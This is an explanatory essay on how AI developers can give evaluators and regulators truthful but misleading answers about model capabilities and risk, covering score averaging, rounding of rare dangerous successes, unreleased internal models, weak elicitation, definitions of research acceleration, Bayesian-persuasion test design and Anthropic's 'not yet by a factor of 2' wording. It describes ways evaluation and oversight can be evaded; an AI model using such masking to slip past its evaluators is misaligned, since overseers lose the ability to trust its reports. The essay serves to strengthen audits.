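Suppose that six of the 200 items in a test are hazardous. An older model solves 120 items, none of them hazardous. The new model solves the same 120 and all six hazardous ones, which raises the score from 60% to 63%. The standard error of a score near 60% on 200 items is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the developer drew 200 other items of the same kind. The developer can therefore truthfully report that the new score is within one standard error of the old one.

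The evaluator should ask how many of the six hazardous items each model solved. The old model solved none, and the new one solved all six. If a model without the dangerous ability had a 10% chance of solving each of these items, it would solve all six about once in a million tests. Yet the new model's overall score may not rise. If it also failed eight ordinary items that the old one solved, its score would fall to 59%.

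Averages over time can hide a recent change in the same way. If research ran at its old pace for nine months and at twice that pace for the next three, the average for the year is only 1.25 times the old pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic accounts for this by separating the speed-up at a given moment from AI's contribution to all progress since October 2025, according to Park's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary in Korean. METR expects the cumulative figure to be generally smaller because AI's influence grew over that period. An evaluator who receives an annual average should ask for monthly figures.

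Rounding matters most for rare successes. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 4 out of 1,000 attempts has a success rate of 0.4%, which a developer can truthfully report as 0% to the nearest percent. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts should expect about four successes. The evaluator should ask for the number of successes and the number of attempts. The number of attempts is useful even if none succeeded, because 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

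### Versions, dates and effort

A developer can also answer truthfully about one model while it has a more dangerous one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release and that appeared to be more powerful than its top Mythos models. An answer about "our released models" would have left out Model 2.

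How far ahead such a model appears also depends on the measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing the causes of past problems inside Anthropic, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model scoring 85% could fully replace its research staff. Including unreleased models can also change an estimated trend. Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

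A true answer can also leave out recent progress. Anthropic's August 14 report covered events only up to July 15. If the pace of progress has doubled, a one-month gap leaves out as much progress as a two-month gap did before. A good follow-up is "What is the best result, as of today, from any model that anyone at the company has used?" The evaluator should also ask when most employees got access to each model. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

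The answer "The model failed the task" can also be true but misleading if elicitation was weak. If the model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a single attempt will probably fail, but fifty independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success. The evaluator should ask what the best result was from any combination of prompts, tools and budget, and whether performance was still rising when the developer stopped.

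### Faster than what?

Some answers mislead because they rely on a narrow definition. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. A developer could truthfully say that a model can't replace its researchers even if the model had doubled their pace.

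That report's conclusion was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the survey's small size and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. The miscount was a mistake, not a true answer that hid something important. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

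"Acceleration" can have several definitions. Park describes an example with invented data in which a measure of progress used to double every year. It now grows ninefold, but would only triple without AI. Growing ninefold is the same as tripling twice, so AI has doubled the pace:

ln 9 / ln 3 = 2

Compared with the past, however, the pace has more than tripled:

ln 9 / ln 2 ≈ 3.2

A developer could truthfully give either figure. An evaluator who asks for all three growth rates can calculate both.

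Employees' productivity is different again. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be consistent with overall progress merely doubling:

1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
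2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If these matter about equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's estimate of the speed-up needed by now is about ten times.

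These steps rest on simple assumptions, and Cotra considers the result very uncertain. But they show how "our staff work 12 times faster" and "progress has not quite doubled" could both be true of the same company. An evaluator who heard only one of these statements could easily overestimate or underestimate the change.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code the company's engineers contributed per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, so readers could learn this without asking a follow-up question.

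A summary of a finding can also leave out a definition. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding covered only well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure that it held for work that is harder to define. Evaluators should therefore ask which tasks a figure covers, especially if they get it second-hand.

### An honest test that lets dangerous models through

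The follow-up questions described so far uncover information the developer left out. But a developer can sometimes get dangerous models approved even if it discloses exactly how its test works and reports every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how with a courtroom example. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but must report the findings honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

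In an audit, the developer takes the prosecutor's place and a regulator takes the judge's. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are safe, and the regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the regulator would refuse every model, because each has only a 30% chance of being safe. With a perfect test, it would approve the 300 safe ones.

The developer can do better with a less accurate test. It designs one that passes all 300 safe models and 300 of the 700 dangerous ones. A model that passes is therefore as likely to be safe as dangerous, and the regulator approves all 600. The developer can't get any more approved, because the 400 models that fail are all dangerous, and passing even one of them would bring the chance that a passing model is safe below 50%.

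The regulator gets no benefit from this test, which prevents it from wrongly refusing 300 safe models but leads it to wrongly approve 300 dangerous ones. A regulator that accepts even odds treats these two mistakes as equally bad, which seems a poor policy if the dangerous models could cause a catastrophe.

A stricter standard helps a great deal. If a share p of models is safe and the regulator requires a chance of safety of at least t, the developer can get at most p/t of all models approved. The reason is that safe models must make up at least a share t of the approved ones, and there are only so many safe models. For p = 30%, the limits are as follows:

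| Chance of safety the regulator requires | Share of dangerous models that pass | Share of all models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 7 | 60% |
| 75% | 1 in 7 | 40% |
| 90% | 1 in 21 | 33.3% |
| 99% | 1 in 231 | 30.3% |

Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge. If a regulator counts a correct decision as a gain of 1, refusing a safe model as 0, and approving a dangerous one as a loss of 2, it should approve only models that are at least 75% likely to be safe. This cuts the share of models approved from 60% to 40%. Robertson finds that loss aversion makes persuasion less effective, but that this result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is.

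A regulator can also benefit from keeping its standard secret. Suppose the developer thinks the regulator is equally likely to require a 50% or a 90% probability that a model is safe. A test designed for the 50% standard gets 60% of models approved half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 30%. A test designed for the 90% standard gets 33.3% approved either way. The developer therefore does better with the stricter test, which passes only 1 in 21 dangerous models.

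The developer also needs to know how common safe models are. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies the same problem for a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty. If a developer wrongly believed that 40% of models were safe, it would design a test that passes two-thirds of the dangerous ones. Only 39% of the models that passed would then be safe, and a regulator who knew the true figures would refuse them all.

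Real regulators rarely know a test's error rates this precisely, so they should ask how often it passes models known to be dangerous. But the judge in the courtroom example already knows this and the problem remains, so the regulator needs a test that the developer did not design. Suppose an independent test passes all safe models and fails 80% of dangerous ones. Of the 600 models that passed the developer's test, it would pass 300 safe models and 60 dangerous ones. Even if the developer's test passed every model, the independent test would pass only 140 of the 700 dangerous ones.

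### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives a real example of an answer about a single threshold. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic describes such a doubling as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the danger has already arrived.

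In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

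In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Park, METR also found that the public version understated the evidence of acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

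Anthropic's wording is defensible. Its best estimate was below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, so "not yet" accurately summarized its view. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, the public version also said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Readers who relied on that version would not have been wrong about the immediate danger, since METR also considered it low.

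Readers of the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic was close to the threshold or far from it. This matters especially for an early warning, because readers may want to prepare before the company is certain it has crossed the line. METR's criticism of the wording is convincing on this point, since "roughly two" is as short as "less than two" and reveals hardly anything more about Anthropic's methods. This doesn't make the public statement false, and the difference between the two versions doesn't show why Anthropic chose its wording.

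An evaluator could have exposed the problem by asking for the central estimate, its margin of error and the probability that the true multiple was above 2. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, an invented figure, and is as likely to be too high as too low. There is then a 46% chance that the true multiple is above 2, so a plain "no" has only a 54% chance of being right. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce the chance that the true multiple is above 2, but readers would need to know by how much.

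They would also need to know what Anthropic was comparing the current pace with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the claim as a comparison with how fast the work would move without AI, whereas the policy compares the current pace with the pace before AI contributed much. In Park's example with invented data, the first comparison gives 2 and the second gives 3.2.

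Later events don't settle which description was better in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's own estimate of about 2 is for October, and METR withheld much of the evidence for it at Anthropic's request.

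### When masking fails

Masking is much harder when the evaluator can choose each question after hearing the last answer. If the evaluator has to submit seven thresholds in advance, the best it can do is space them evenly between 1 and 3, which narrows the multiple to a range of 0.25. Choosing them one at a time narrows it to 0.016, which would take 127 thresholds if they were fixed in advance. A few follow-up questions can therefore reveal more than a long questionnaire, as long as the people answering have the figures. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR received answers to more than two dozen follow-up questions, which gave it a way to test the reasoning behind a small survey.

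Overlapping questions can uncover something the developer won't discuss directly. In the 200-item test, the developer might refuse to say how many of the six hazardous items the new model solved. But if it reports that the model solved 126 of all 200 items and 120 of the other 194, the evaluator can subtract to find that the model solved all six. As with task 57, this requires exact totals from the same run.

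The same approach can reveal inconsistent definitions. In Park's example, progress is 3.2 times as fast as in the past, and AI accounts for a factor of 2, so everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.6 (3.2 divided by 2). If the developer separately reports that other causes contributed almost nothing, it must be using a different definition in at least one of its answers, and the evaluator should ask which.

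Neither method helps if the evaluator doesn't know there is something to ask about. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed this in its August report. An outside evaluator who asked whether the released models had such filters could have received a truthful yes and never thought to ask about contractors.

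A duty to volunteer relevant facts would cover such cases. American securities law has a limited version of this duty. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided that the antifraud provision at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing. An audit agreement could cover both.

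If developers must disclose everything "relevant", they have to judge what is relevant, and they may bury the important facts among hundreds of minor ones. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long. A better clause would require the developer to disclose any known fact that could plausibly put an answer on the other side of an agreed threshold, and to list the five facts most likely to change the evaluator's conclusion. Under such a clause, the developer that answered "not yet by a factor of 2" would also have had to say that exceeding 2 was plausible.

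OpenAI's statement about GPT-5, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, worked like a narrower form of this duty. But such a duty covers only what the developer knows, so a developer can avoid finding bad results by not running the test. The evaluator should also ask which tests the developer considered but did not run, and why.
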